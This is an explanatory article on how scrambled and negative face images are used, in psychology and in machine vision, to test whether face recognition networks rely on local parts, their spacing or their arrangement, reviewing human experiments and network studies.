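# Scrambled and negative faces as tests of what image classifiers rely on

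## What the tests ask, and the terms they use

Scrambled and negative faces are altered photographs that researchers use to find out which information a viewer needs to recognise a face. In a scrambled face, the eyes, nose and mouth, or square blocks of the picture, are rearranged. In a negative face, light and dark are swapped, as in a photographic negative. Psychologists first used both in experiments on people, and computer vision researchers now use them to test image classifiers. These are programs that assign an image to a category such as "dog" or to a particular person. Nearly all of them are now neural networks, which are large systems of simple arithmetic whose settings come from training on examples.

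### Equal accuracy, different information

The usual measure of a classifier is accuracy, the share of test images it gets right. High accuracy on ordinary photographs does not show which cues (kinds of information in the image) produced the right answers. *Restricted Receptive Fields for Face Verification* (Ozturk, Bhatta and colleagues, 2025) compares two face recognition networks trained on the same photographs. One takes in the whole face, at 112 by 112 pixels. The other processes 33 overlapping patches of 28 by 28 pixels separately and averages the results, with no record of where each patch came from. Over seven test collections, the first averaged 95.09% correct and the second 95.07%. The second network scored almost as well without ever examining an eye and a mouth together, so the first network's score does not show whether it examines them together, though it could.

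Two systems can give identical answers by different strategies. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) gives the example of Quicksort and Mergesort, which return the same ordered list by different steps. The paper proposes a finer comparison than accuracy, which is whether two systems make mistakes on the same images more often than chance would produce. Two unrelated systems that are each right 95% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on about 90.5% of images by chance (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05), so only agreement beyond that level counts. Low agreement beyond chance is evidence that the strategies differ, but it does not identify the cue that either system used.

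*The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) uses the term "decision-basis multiplicity" for cases where models of comparable performance give the same answer to the same input but rely on different features. It looks for such cases with attribution methods, which score each feature of an input by its apparent share in the decision, and it warns that disagreement between two sets of scores is not conclusive evidence of different mechanisms. A more direct approach is to change the picture and see what happens to the answer.

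Suppose a network correctly identifies a woman in a photograph. Scrambling the photograph means cutting it into square tiles and shuffling them. Each tile still holds its piece of skin, eyelash or lip at the same brightness, but the eyes no longer lie above the nose. Making a negative of the original means subtracting each pixel's brightness from 255, on the usual scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white). A forehead pixel at 180 becomes 75 and an eye pixel at 60 becomes 195. The two still differ by 120, and nothing in the face has moved, but the eye is now lighter than the forehead. The term "contrast polarity" refers to which of two neighbouring regions is lighter, and a negative reverses it everywhere.

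The two pictures test different hypotheses about the same network. If the network relies on the contents of small regions, it should still identify the woman from the scrambled face. If it relies on how those regions are arranged, it should fail on the scrambled face but may still identify her from the negative, unless it also relies on the original contrast polarity. Real results are rarely this clear, because a drop in accuracy also depends on what else the alteration damaged.

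Geirhos and colleagues defend using unnatural pictures to study a system built for natural ones. They point out that neuroscientists learned a great deal about cells in the visual system by testing them with plain bars. Ordinary faces can also be too easy a test to separate rival accounts. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (Guo, Schütt and colleagues, 2026) compared six networks as predictors of how similar people judge two faces to be. No network did significantly better than any other on randomly chosen, front-facing synthetic faces. Differences appeared once the researchers generated faces on which the networks' predictions disagreed.

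### From pixels to an embedding

A computer stores a colour photograph as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. A convolutional neural network (CNN) passes small filters over this grid. A filter is a set of weights, often three pixels by three. At each position the network multiplies the weights by the values beneath them and adds up the products. A filter with positive weights in its top row and negative weights in its bottom row gives a large positive number where a light strip lies above a dark one, as a forehead often does above an eyebrow, and a negative number where dark lies above light. Many networks then set negative numbers to zero, so this filter responds to only one contrast polarity, light above dark, though training may well produce a second filter with the signs swapped.

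Later layers apply further filters to the output of earlier ones, and the network shrinks the grid along the way, so each number in a late layer depends on a wide region of the photograph. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2025) summarise the usual sequence in *The Performance of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks in Face Recognition*. Convolution and pooling (a shrinking step) extract increasingly abstract features, then fully connected layers, in which every output draws on every input, classify the image. In the whole-face network that Ozturk and colleagues tested, a photograph ends up as a 7-by-7 grid with 512 numbers at each position, and a fully connected layer reduces these 25,088 numbers to 512. That layer has separate weights for each position, so the same pattern can affect the output differently at the top of the face and at the bottom.

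A vision transformer first cuts the image into square patches and turns each into a list of numbers. In a step called self-attention, it then updates each list by mixing in a weighted share of all the others, with weights that depend on what the patches contain. An eye patch and a mouth patch can affect one another from the first layer, whereas in a CNN the eye and mouth can do so only once the filters' regions are wide enough to cover both. Self-attention alone takes no account of where a patch came from, so designers add a code for position. Kim, Jain and Liu (2025), in *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition*, describe one version that ties this code to landmarks on the face. They regard neither transformers nor CNNs as best for every purpose, since transformers have shown slightly higher accuracy on some tests but often need more training data.

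Both kinds of network can represent a face as a single list of numbers, its embedding. To judge how alike two faces are, a program usually takes the cosine of the angle between their embeddings a and b:

similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, and the bottom divides out their lengths. The result is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Training brings photographs of the same person close together in angle and moves those of different people apart. ArcFace, a widely used training method, makes this harder by scoring the correct person as if the angle were larger by a fixed margin, so the network must group each person's photographs more tightly. The trained network can then compare people who were not in its training set.

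An embedding is a list of numbers, none of them labelled with a feature such as "distance between the eyes". Kim and colleagues note that scars, expression and age all go into the same list, which makes it hard to tell what contributed to a match. This is a large part of why researchers experiment with altered faces.

### The tasks and the training

Face recognition covers several tasks, which do not all need the same information. The first is face detection, which NIST, the US standards institute, describes in a test plan as reporting the locations of faces in images. Detection can rely on what all faces have in common. Systems then usually align the face by shifting and rotating the picture to put the eyes, nose and mouth in standard positions. Both steps matter when testing with scrambled faces. If a complete system fails on a scrambled face, the detector may have found no face, and the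 network that compares identities may never have received the picture.

In face identification, a system searches a gallery of known people to find out who a face belongs to. Kim and colleagues divide this task into closed retrieval, where the person is always in the gallery, and open search, where the system must also report when nobody matches. In face verification, a system decides whether two images show the same person, as when a phone checks its owner's face before unlocking. It accepts the pair if the similarity of their embeddings exceeds a threshold. Both tasks need information that differs between people. Their scores can't be compared directly, because guessing is right half the time in verification with equal numbers of matching and non-matching pairs, but only one time in a thousand in a closed gallery of a thousand people.

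What a network learns depends on its training as well as its design. A face-trained network has learned to tell individual people apart by their faces. An object-trained network has learned to name kinds of object, usually from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The two can have the same design, as when Guo and colleagues trained the same CNN architecture once on face identities and once on ImageNet categories.

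Strehle, Bendiksen and O’Toole (2024), in *Deep convolutional neural networks are sensitive to face configuration*, explain why training on objects and training on faces might favour different cues. The relative positions of a house's windows do little to help identify it as a house. But every face has the same parts in the same order, so small differences in spacing may help tell similar faces apart. A result from an object-trained network therefore may not carry over to a face-trained one, even if both have the same layers.

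### Words borrowed from psychology

Most of the vocabulary for these cues comes from psychology, where the terms have never had settled meanings. Maurer, Le Grand and Mondloch (2002), in *The many faces of configural processing*, distinguished three things that researchers meant by "configural processing": noticing that the parts form a face, binding them into a whole, and registering the distances between them. They reported "no consensus about terminology". Piepers and Robbins (2012), in *A Review and Clarification of the Terms “holistic,” “configural,” and “relational”*, still found much the same confusion.

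The clearest distinction in that literature is between two kinds of configuration. First-order configuration is the arrangement all faces share: two eyes above a nose above a mouth. Second-order configuration is the distances between those parts, which vary from face to face. Moving the eyes slightly apart changes the second-order configuration but not the first-order one. Psychologists commonly link first-order configuration to detecting a face and second-order configuration to telling faces apart. According to Piepers and Robbins, writers who say "configuration" without elaborating normally mean the second-order kind. They also describe a model by the psychologist Gillian Rhodes in which "first-order features" are the separate parts. "First-order" can therefore refer to the layout of the eyes, nose and mouth in one paper and to the individual parts in another.

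"Holistic" is harder to define. In its strictest sense, it means that people store a face as an undivided template, with no separate record of its parts. Piepers and Robbins find this version poorly supported, partly because it would require a new template of each person for every viewpoint, expression and hairstyle. They prefer a model in which people process the whole and the parts in parallel. Psychologists who accept that model still disagree about whether the whole includes the shapes of the parts or only the spacing between them. A yawn, for example, hardly alters the spacing if it is measured between the centres of the parts, but greatly increases it between the edges of the nose and the lower lip. Engineers use the term more loosely. Kim and colleagues apply it to Eigenfaces, a 1990s method that describes a whole face image as a weighted sum of standard images.

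For tests on networks, it is more useful to define holistic processing more narrowly, as combining parts so that how one part is represented depends on the others. A network can register the distances between parts without doing this. For example, its embedding might change whenever the eyes move apart, while its response to the mouth stays the same whatever eyes are above it.

A local feature, by contrast, is information in a small region of the image that doesn't depend on the rest of the image, such as the curve of a nostril or the texture of an eyebrow. The word "feature" is also ambiguous. Psychologists often use it to mean an eye, a nose or a mouth, while engineers use it to mean any quantity that a network computes from an image. "Part" is a clearer word for what these psychologists mean.

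### Sensitivity and reliance

A network is sensitive to a cue if changing the cue changes the network's representation or output. It relies on a cue if its correct answers depend on the cue being present and intact.

Strehle and colleagues measured sensitivity. They made pairs of images of the same face, for example one with the eyes closer together and one with the eyes farther apart, and took one minus the cosine similarity of the two embeddings. Any value above zero means that the alteration changed the embedding, but the system's answer may stay the same. Suppose a verification system accepts a pair of photographs as the same person when their similarity is above 0.4, and moving the eyes lowers the similarity of two photographs of one man from 0.8 to 0.6. The system is sensitive to eye spacing but still answers correctly. Reliance is the stronger property, because a right answer cannot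 become wrong unless the output changes.

Tests of reliance remove or weaken a cue and measure how recognition changes. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) measures the accuracy that remains after shape, texture or colour is suppressed. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) measures how much a category's score changes in each image when the cue is removed and the rest of the scene is kept as nearly the same as possible. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) separates reliance from cue preference, which is which cue the network follows when two cues point to different answers. A picture with the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant tests preference, but it does not directly show how much the network needs either cue in an ordinary photograph of a cat.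 Reliance on a cue is a fault, called a shortcut, only if the resulting rule fails under conditions the system is meant to handle.

### From psychology to machine vision

Researchers used these tests on people for several decades before applying them to machine vision. Robert Yin's 1969 study of upside-down faces set the pattern of altering a face and measuring how much worse people recognise it. Galper (1970) tested negatives in *Recognition of faces in photographic negative*, and Sormaz et al. (2013) begin their history of research on negative faces with that work. In 1993, James Tanaka and Martha Farah used scrambled faces as a comparison when they tested whether people recognise a nose or mouth better within a face than alone. Researchers later ran the same experiments on computer models. *A specialized face-processing network consistent with the representational geometry of monkey face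 patches* (2015) reports three of them, including inversion, on a model of face processing. Strehle and colleagues applied another method from psychology to face-trained networks, shifting parts of faces or swapping them between faces. Burgert and colleagues shuffled square patches of object photographs, in three-by-three and six-by-six grids, and showed the results to both volunteers and networks. *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing* (2026) uses an eight-by-eight shuffle as a control for current vision models. The shuffle breaks up the arrangement of photograph regions that happen to look like faces, while keeping their colours and local texture.

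## Scrambling: what it removes from a face and what it leaves

Moving whole parts of a face and shuffling a grid of squares both put the features in the wrong places, but they differ in what else they damage, which affects what researchers can conclude from a result.

### Moving whole parts

Tanaka and Farah (1993), in *Parts and Wholes in Face Recognition*, used a computer to build faces from a small stock of eyes, noses and mouths placed in a shared face outline. They also made a scrambled version of each face, which kept the same parts and outline but put the parts in fixed wrong places. The nose, for example, was always below and to the left of the mouth.

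Scrambling the parts of a face removes the first-order configuration, because the eyes no longer lie above the nose, nor the nose above the mouth. It also removes the second-order configuration, because the distances between parts are much the same in every scrambled face and so can't help to tell one from another. Each part stays whole and upright, and the picture's average brightness hardly changes.

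However, scrambled faces that all share one arrangement still have a predictable layout. *The Fusiform Face Area Is Engaged in Holistic, Not Parts-Based, Representation of Faces* (2012) also used one constant non-face arrangement, and it points out that viewers could learn to expect the left eye in one position and the nose in another, just as they can with ordinary faces. A constant arrangement suits a test of the normal face layout in particular, but a researcher who wants to remove every predictable layout has to vary the arrangement.

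Schwaninger, Lobmaier and Collishaw (2002), in *Role of Featural and Configural Information in Familiar and Unfamiliar Face Recognition*, asked 41 people to list the parts of a face and kept those that more than 80% named: eyes, eyebrows, nose, forehead, cheeks, mouth and chin. They cut photographs into these ten pieces and rearranged them in four ways, none of which left a piece in its natural place or its natural relation to its neighbours. They packed the pieces closely to keep the area of the image about the same. But because they also moved the forehead, cheeks and chin, the outline of the head disappeared.

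Scrambling a face can strengthen or weaken the brain's response to it, and whether the outline survives seems to matter a good deal. Towler, Parketny and Eimer (2015), in *Perceptual face processing in developmental prosopagnosia*, kept the outline but moved both eyes to one side of the face and the nose and mouth to the other. They measured the N170, an electrical brain response that appears within a fifth of a second and is stronger for faces than for other objects. In ten people with normal face recognition, scrambled faces produced a larger N170 than intact ones, and it peaked slightly later (at 159 milliseconds instead of 155). Ten people with developmental prosopagnosia, a lifelong difficulty in recognising faces, showed no such increase as a group. Towler and colleagues also cite earlier work in which the N170 became much weaker once the picture was too scrambled to look like a face.

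### Shuffling a grid of blocks

The grid method works on any picture because it doesn't require deciding what counts as a part. Freud, Culham and colleagues (2017), in *The large-scale organization of shape processing in the ventral and dorsal pathways*, used it on pictures of objects. They divided each picture with an invisible grid and rearranged the squares at random, in graded steps from intact to heavily scrambled. The shuffle keeps every pixel, so the average brightness and the range of light and dark don't change.

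The effect of scrambling depends on the size of the blocks. In a face image 112 pixels wide, a two-by-two grid gives blocks 56 pixels wide, each of which may hold an eye, its eyebrow and part of the nose. Shuffling them preserves the distances within each block and changes only the relations between blocks. *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces* (2024) reports that shuffling four quadrants was enough to disrupt the face-like look of objects in which people see illusory faces. In an eight-by-eight grid, the blocks are 14 pixels wide and many of the borders cut through an eye or the mouth. In a sixteen-by-sixteen grid, they are 7 pixels wide, and little remains except skin texture, colour and fragments of edges.

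A random shuffle leaves an average of one block in its original place, however many blocks there are. One block is a sixty-fourth of the picture in an eight-by-eight grid, but a quarter of it in a two-by-two grid, where one shuffle in 24 restores the original face. Choosing the arrangements deliberately is therefore safer with coarse grids.

| Method | First-order configuration | Second-order configuration | Parts | Image statistics |
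|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving parts inside the outline | Lost | Lost | Whole | Nearly unchanged |
| Cutting up the whole face by parts and repacking it | Lost | Lost | Whole, with cut edges | Colours mostly kept, outline lost |
| Shuffling large blocks | Partly kept within blocks | Partly kept within blocks | Mostly whole | Same pixel values, some new edges |
| Shuffling small blocks | Lost | Lost | Cut into fragments | Same pixel values, many new edges |

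### What a sum of patches predicts

Scrambling is useful for testing networks because one simple kind of network should be completely unaffected by it. Suppose a network cuts an image into n patches, scores each patch separately as evidence for a person or category c, and adds up the results:

S_c = f_c(x₁) + f_c(x₂) + … + f_c(xₙ)

Here x₁ is the content of the first patch and f_c(x₁) is the evidence it provides for c. Moving whole patches around changes only the order of the terms in the sum, so every score stays the same, and so does the network's answer.

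Now suppose the score also contains terms for pairs of patches:

S_c = Σ f_c(xᵢ) + Σ g_c(xᵢ, xⱼ, i, j)

Each g term depends on what two patches contain and on their positions i and j. One might, for example, raise a woman's score when her eyes lie directly above her nose. Shuffling changes the patches at i and j, which changes the g terms and, in general, the score.

An invented example shows how this works. Cut a photograph of a woman called Anna into four horizontal strips, and suppose that a network must decide whether it shows Anna or Beth. The strips provide this evidence:

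| Strip | Evidence for Anna | Evidence for Beth |
|---|---|---|
| Hair | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Eyes | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Nose | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Mouth | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Sum | 3.0 | 2.7 |

A network that only adds up the strips answers "Anna", by 3.0 to 2.7, in all 24 possible orders.

A network with pair terms might add 1.2 to Anna's score when these eyes are directly above this nose, and 0.6 when the nose is directly above this mouth. Anna then wins on the intact face by 4.8 to 2.7. If the strips are rearranged to run mouth, hair, nose, eyes from top to bottom, both bonuses disappear and Anna wins by only 3.0 to 2.7. The network is sensitive to the arrangement, though in this case its correct answer does not rely on it. If Anna's eyes had added 1.1 instead of 1.5, the network would still have recognised her intact face, by 4.4 to 2.7, but she would have lost by 2.6 to 2.7 after the same shuffle.

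A network can also fail on scrambled faces without any pair terms. Suppose it adds up the strips' scores but counts the second strip from the top twice, because the eyes are usually there. On the intact face, Anna scores 4.5 and Beth 3.6. On the shuffled face, the second strip is hair, and Beth scores 3.5 to Anna's 3.4. The failure shows that the network treats positions differently, but it doesn't show that the network combines one part with another.

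The prediction of no change also requires the blocks to match the network's patches. The patch-averaging network that Ozturk and colleagues tested comes close to a pure sum. But its 33 patches, each 28 pixels wide, overlap, and blocks of that size divide its 112-pixel images into only 16 squares. At least 17 patches must therefore cross a border between blocks, and after a shuffle they would contain pieces of unrelated blocks. The output would probably change somewhat, even though the network has no information about arrangements wider than 28 pixels. For a network like this, the effect of shuffling should be small when the blocks are much larger than the patches and grow as the blocks shrink.

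### How people recognise scrambled faces

Tanaka and Farah tested whether people store a face as a set of separate parts. Twenty students learned the names of six intact faces and six scrambled ones, then took two kinds of test. In one, they saw two noses and had to choose, say, Larry's. In the other, they saw two whole faces that differed only in the nose and had to choose Larry's. Guessing would give 50% on either test. Only the nose distinguished the choices, so students who had stored the parts separately should have done about equally well on both.

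With intact faces, the students chose correctly 62% of the time for parts alone and 73% for whole faces. With scrambled faces, they chose correctly 71% of the time for parts alone and 64% for whole faces. The difference between the two patterns was statistically significant, although the seven-point drop for scrambled faces was not significant by itself. Most of the contrast seems to come from the whole faces. The students did reliably better with whole intact faces than with whole scrambled ones, while the gap between 62% and 71% for isolated parts could be chance. This suggests that the normal arrangement helped, rather than that the parts of normal faces were hard to remember.

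Tanaka and Farah acknowledged that scrambled faces might be too unnatural for a fair comparison, since people might remember any scrambled object part by part. They therefore repeated the test with upside-down faces, which keep the parts in their normal arrangement, and again found no whole-face benefit (64% for parts alone, 65% for whole faces). A third experiment used houses, whose doors and windows also have a regular layout, to check whether any coherent, upright object would give the benefit found with intact faces. Students recognised 81% of house parts alone and 79% within the house, compared with 65% and 77% for face parts. The lack of a whole-object benefit for houses, which are ordinary images, makes the face result more convincing, though it does not show how much the strangeness of scrambled faces contributed to the first experiment.

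Scrambling changes both kinds of configuration. To separate them, Tanaka and Sengco (1997), in *Features and their configuration in face recognition*, left the eyes above the nose and changed only the gap between the eyes, from 4 pixels to 14 or the reverse. Their 24 students recognised 65% of parts alone, 72% in a face with the new eye spacing and 77% in a face with the original spacing. A normal layout therefore helped somewhat even with the wrong spacing, and the right spacing helped further. Changing the eye spacing also seemed to affect memory for parts that had not moved. Accuracy fell from 81% to 74% for mouths and from 72% to 70% for noses, but the combined drop was just short of statistical significance. This rather weak result is the experiment's most direct evidence for holistic processing, in the sense of one part depending on the others.

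People may still be able to recognise a scrambled face. Schwaninger and colleagues tested this with a design that separates the parts of a face from their arrangement. Thirty-six students studied ten faces, then looked at 20 pictures and decided whether each showed a face they had studied. One group of 12 saw scrambled faces, which keep the parts but lose their arrangement. Another saw blurred faces, which keep the arrangement but lose the detail of the parts. The last group, the control, saw faces that were both scrambled and blurred. The design depends on these faces being unrecognisable, because otherwise either the blur would be leaving usable detail in the parts or the scrambling would be leaving usable arrangement. The researchers ran pilot studies to find a blur strong enough to prevent recognition, then applied the same blur to the whole faces.

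They measured recognition as d′, which compares correct and mistaken claims to recognise a face:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of studied faces that people call familiar, F is the share of new faces that they call familiar, and z converts each share into standard deviations on a bell curve. Guessing gives a d′ of 0. Someone who calls 72% of the studied faces and 28% of the new ones familiar has a d′ of about 1.2. In a second experiment, another 36 students did the same task with the faces of people they knew.

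| Faces at test | d′, unfamiliar people | d′, familiar people |
|---|---|---|
| Scrambled | 1.19 | 2.19 |
| Blurred | 1.67 | 2.92 |
| Scrambled and blurred | −0.22 | 0.19 |

People recognised both scrambled and blurred faces well above chance, but performed at chance when faces were both scrambled and blurred. Collishaw and Hole (2000), in *Featural and configurational processes in the recognition of faces of different familiarity*, had found the same pattern with the faces of celebrities and strangers. People can therefore recognise a face from its parts without their usual arrangement, or from the arrangement without detailed parts. This is compatible with Tanaka and Farah's result, because people may recognise a scrambled face from its parts and still benefit from seeing those parts in their normal places. Schwaninger and colleagues note that their results do not rule out an interaction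 when both kinds of information are available.

No group saw intact faces at test, so the results do not show how much scrambling reduced recognition. The scrambled faces were in colour while the other two kinds were in grey, so skin tone or lip colour may account for part of the success in recognising them.

People can also score higher with scrambled faces than with blurred ones. Lobmaier, Bölte and colleagues (2010), in *Configural and featural processing in humans with congenital prosopagnosia*, showed people a scrambled or blurred face for two seconds, then an intact one, and asked whether both were the same person. The six people with normal face recognition averaged a d′ of 3.83 with scrambled faces and 1.58 with blurred ones. With so few people the exact figures are uncertain, but the order is the reverse of that in the memory experiment. How useful people find parts or arrangement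 seems to depend on the task and the pictures.

A follow-up to the 2002 study, *Two Routes to Face Perception* (2009), put the parts back in the right order (the first-order configuration) but at the wrong distances. People recognised these faces no better than scrambled ones. This is hard to reconcile with Tanaka and Sengco's finding that students did better with a face at the wrong eye spacing than with an isolated part. But the 2009 study compared its faces with scrambled ones, which still contain all of a person's parts, rather than with a single part, and Tanaka and Sengco altered only one distance.

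Wallraven, Schwaninger and Bülthoff (2005), in *Learning from humans*, built a computer program to recognise the same pictures. It finds small patches where brightness changes sharply, such as the corners of the mouth, and matches them between two images in two ways. One process gives most weight to what the patches look like and checks only the distances to their nearest neighbours. The other gives more weight to the distances between patches that are far apart. Only the first recognised scrambled faces, only the second recognised blurred ones, and neither worked on faces that were both. The researchers chose the program's settings to fit the human results, so its results are not independent evidence of how people recognise faces. They do show that matching small patches, with little regard to the overall layout, is enough to recognise scrambled faces, which people can also recognise.

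### New edges, cut parts and lost outlines

Scrambling also adds straight edges that were not in the original face, because brightness usually changes suddenly where two blocks from different places meet. The first layers of a network respond to such edges, and smaller blocks produce more of them. In a 112-pixel image, a filter three pixels wide straddles a block border at about 4% of its positions with a two-by-two grid, 24% with an eight-by-eight grid and 47% with a sixteen-by-sixteen grid. Later layers combine information from wider regions, so the borders affect an even larger share of what they compute. A network may therefore fail on scrambled faces partly because of the added edges, whether or not it relies on the arrangement of the face.

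The human visual system responds to these borders too. Using brain scans, Freud and colleagues found that heavier scrambling increased activity at the very back of the brain, where visual processing in the cortex begins. They attribute this to the extra edges and fine detail. They also note that the grid method breaks continuous contours and makes it harder to separate an object from its background.

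Cutting through a part causes a different problem. Suppose a network identifies a woman entirely from the shape of her left eye, wherever it appears in the picture. It would still do well if a researcher moved the whole eye to her chin, but it might well fail if a grid cut the eye into four. That failure would look like dependence on arrangement, although the network only needed one intact part. Moving whole parts avoids this problem, but requires the researcher to decide by hand where each part ends. Schwaninger and colleagues blended the edges of their cuts over two pixels, which makes the borders less sharp but does not remove them.

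Losing the outline of the head can also lower recognition, since head shape differs between people. Lobmaier and colleagues therefore first cropped every face to the same oval, which removed head shape and hairline as cues from both the intact and the scrambled faces.

Other methods avoid the borders, but each changes something else. In their second experiment, Freud and colleagues warped the picture smoothly, which made the object unrecognisable but left a single shape with a clear boundary. One object-responsive region on the side of the brain was less sensitive to this warping than to grid scrambling. Much of its response to grid scrambling may therefore have come from the loss of a coherent shape rather than the loss of a recognisable object. *Differences in selectivity to natural images in early visual areas (V1–V3)* (2017) describes almost the opposite approach, which divides a picture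 into an eight-by-eight grid and leaves each square in place but scrambles the fine patterns inside it. This keeps the overall amount of coarse and fine detail but destroys the local features that a grid shuffle is meant to preserve. With networks, researchers can also shuffle internal features instead of pixels, or use visual anagrams, which are pictures whose pieces form a different natural-looking image when rearranged.

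## Moved and rearranged parts: how face recognition networks respond

Few researchers have shown fully scrambled faces to networks trained to identify people. Most of the evidence comes from smaller changes that leave the face looking normal, such as moving the eyes slightly apart. These experiments test whether a network is sensitive to the distances between parts (second-order configuration), but not whether it depends on the eyes being above the nose.

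### Direct tests with scrambled faces

The most direct test is in *Invariant visual object recognition* (2015), which compares two older computer models of how the brain recognises objects, VisNet and HMAX. VisNet's learning rule links pictures shown close together in time, so different views of one face come to activate the same units. HMAX relies more on a fixed bank of image filters, and some of its units store the filters' response to one training picture.

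The test used the faces of eight people, each in five views. After training on the intact faces, VisNet identified all of them correctly. The researchers then cut each face into quarters and rearranged the quarters at random. VisNet's accuracy fell to 12.5%, the same as guessing among eight people. One VisNet unit that had responded to all five views of one person, and to nobody else, stopped responding altogether. An HMAX unit, chosen because it distinguished the intact faces well, responded about as strongly to the scrambled faces as to the intact ones. The researchers concluded that VisNet had learned the shape of the whole face, while HMAX was using texture or small features that survive scrambling.

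VisNet got its perfect score on the same pictures it had trained on, so part of the fall could reflect difficulty with any new picture. That probably isn't the whole explanation, because in another experiment in the same paper, VisNet correctly identified 72% of objects from angles it had not trained on, where guessing would also have scored 12.5%. The HMAX result is harder to interpret, because a unit that stays active might respond just as strongly to somebody else's scrambled face, and so might not help identify the right person.

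Neither model is a modern face-trained network. *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing* tests current vision models on shuffled tiles, but it measures their response to face-like patterns in objects, not their ability to identify a person. Its design is still useful for future tests of identity because it pairs the shuffled picture with two other controls. One is a patch of the region's average colour, which removes all structure. The other is a crop from elsewhere in the same photograph, which keeps the lighting and the camera but has no face-like arrangement.

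An experiment on people would also be easy to adapt to networks. In *The Fusiform Face Area Is Engaged in Holistic, Not Parts-Based, Representation*, 13 people judged whether the parts of two faces differed. They were right 84.7% of the time when both faces were intact and 72.7% when both were scrambled. A network that processed each part separately should be equally accurate in both conditions.

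Face detectors may reject scrambled faces, and they sometimes fail even on ordinary photographs. When Naphtali Abudarham and colleagues prepared pictures of 15 people with their heads half turned, their alignment program found no face in four of them. Researchers testing scrambled faces therefore need to report how many pictures the detector rejected, or bypass it and crop the pictures by hand.

### Moving parts compared with swapping them

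The most detailed study of smaller displacements is by Strehle and colleagues, who used front-facing photographs of 144 women. They used 48 as target faces and the other 96 as donors of replacement parts, two for each target. In Photoshop, they made eight altered versions of each target face, for a total of 384 images. Four versions changed the spacing by moving the eyes closer together or farther apart, or the mouth up or down. The other four replaced the eyes or the mouth with those of one of the two donors.

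They then paired each image with its opposite, such as eyes moved closer together and eyes moved farther apart, or one donor's mouth and the other donor's mouth. For each of the 192 pairs, they measured dissimilarity as one minus the cosine similarity of the two embeddings, using two face-trained networks of very different design that both produce 512-number embeddings. In both networks, changing the spacing altered the embeddings more than swapping parts did. With other effects set aside, the type of alteration explained 78% of the variation in dissimilarity in one network and 81% in the other. Moving the mouth had a larger effect than moving the eyes, but swapping the mouth had about the same effect as swapping the eyes. The two networks largely agreed on which pairs differed most (a correlation of 0.92), so the result does not seem specific to one design.

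To check whether the spacing changes had simply altered the photographs more than the swaps had, Strehle and colleagues treated each photograph as a list of its pixels' red, green and blue values and applied the same measure to these lists. The spacing changes had altered the pixels more, but the type of alteration explained only about 10% of the variation. Dissimilarity grew from pixels to embeddings for the spacing pairs and stayed about the same for the swapped pairs. Strehle and colleagues conclude that the networks enhance information about spacing and leave information about parts unchanged.

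The word "unchanged" is too strong, because pixel lists and embeddings do not share a scale. Pixel values are never negative, and two photographs that differ only around the mouth have nearly all their values in common, so their lists point in almost the same direction. A dissimilarity of 0.02 between pixels may therefore not mean the same as 0.02 between embeddings. Pixel difference is also a poor measure of how much a face has changed, since shifting a whole photograph by a few pixels alters many values but leaves the face the same. It is safer to conclude only that the dissimilarity from spacing changes exceeded that from swaps by far more in the embeddings than in the pixels.

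A more serious weakness is that the researchers set the size of the spacing changes by eye, moving the eyes or mouth until the face looked just noticeably different from the original, with no fixed limit. The size of a swap depended on how much the two donors happened to differ. Smaller movements, or donors with less similar mouths, might have reduced the gap or reversed it. A fairer comparison would measure both changes against the natural variation between people. It could move the mouth by one standard deviation of mouth position among women and choose donor mouths that differ by one standard deviation in shape. The experiment is good evidence that the networks are sensitive to spacing, but weak evidence that spacing affects them more than parts do.

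Alignment could also distort this kind of test. Suppose a researcher moves the eyes from 40 pixels apart to 44, and a program then rescales every photograph to put the eyes 40 pixels apart. The program shrinks the altered picture by about 9%, which restores the normal eye spacing but makes the nose, mouth and head too small. The network would then be responding to a change the researcher did not intend. Programs that also use the nose and mouth as reference points would spread the error across the face. Strehle and colleagues do not describe an alignment step, so it is unclear whether this affected their results.

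Face-trained networks can be very sensitive to alignment. *ARoFace* (2024) reports scores on a large test collection for a network trained with ArcFace, before and after deliberately misaligning the faces. The score fell from 95.31% to 16.17% at the strictest of four settings, but only from 98.54% to 91.11% at the most lenient. The misalignment did not move any part of the face relative to the others, so if scores drop sharply after the eyes or mouth are moved, part of the drop could come from where the face sits in the frame.

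### Features that matter more than eye spacing

Other research suggests that eye spacing is not especially important to face-trained networks. Abudarham, Grosbard and Yovel (2021), in *Face recognition depends on specialized mechanisms tuned to view-invariant facial features*, built on their group's earlier experiments with people. Volunteers compared pairs of faces on 20 features. They were good at detecting differences in hair, lip thickness, eye colour, eye shape and eyebrow thickness, even between different views of the head. The group calls these features "critical". When the researchers replaced four or five of them in photographs of celebrities, nobody recognised the celebrities. People were worse at judging the "non-critical" features, which include the distance between the eyes, the proportions of the face, mouth size and nose shape. Changing these did not make a face look like someone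 else's.

Abudarham and colleagues trained a network on 300 photographs of each of 1,000 people. It reached 96.5% on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard verification test, compared with 69.8% for a network of the same design trained on ImageNet. For each of 25 people, they measured the distance between the embedding of a reference photograph and those of four others: another photograph of that person, the same photograph with critical features changed, the same photograph with non-critical features changed, and a photograph of someone else. Critical changes moved the face-trained network's embedding farther than non-critical changes, although both altered the pixels by similar amounts.

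A follow-up study by Rosemblaum, Guy and colleagues (2025), *Concurrent emergence of view invariance, sensitivity to critical features*, found that changing critical features moved a fully trained network's embedding about as far as replacing the person. Changing non-critical features moved it significantly less, though still more than using a different photograph of the same person.

These findings do not directly contradict those of Strehle and colleagues. The non-critical changes combined eye spacing with mouth size, nose shape and other features, so they do not show the effect of spacing alone. The critical changes altered several features at once, including the hair, which covers a large area, while Strehle and colleagues swapped only the eyes or only the mouth. The studies also used different faces, white men in one and women in the other. But Abudarham and colleagues also measured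 the usual dissimilarity between two people, which Strehle and colleagues did not. This makes the dissimilarity between two versions of a face easier to interpret.

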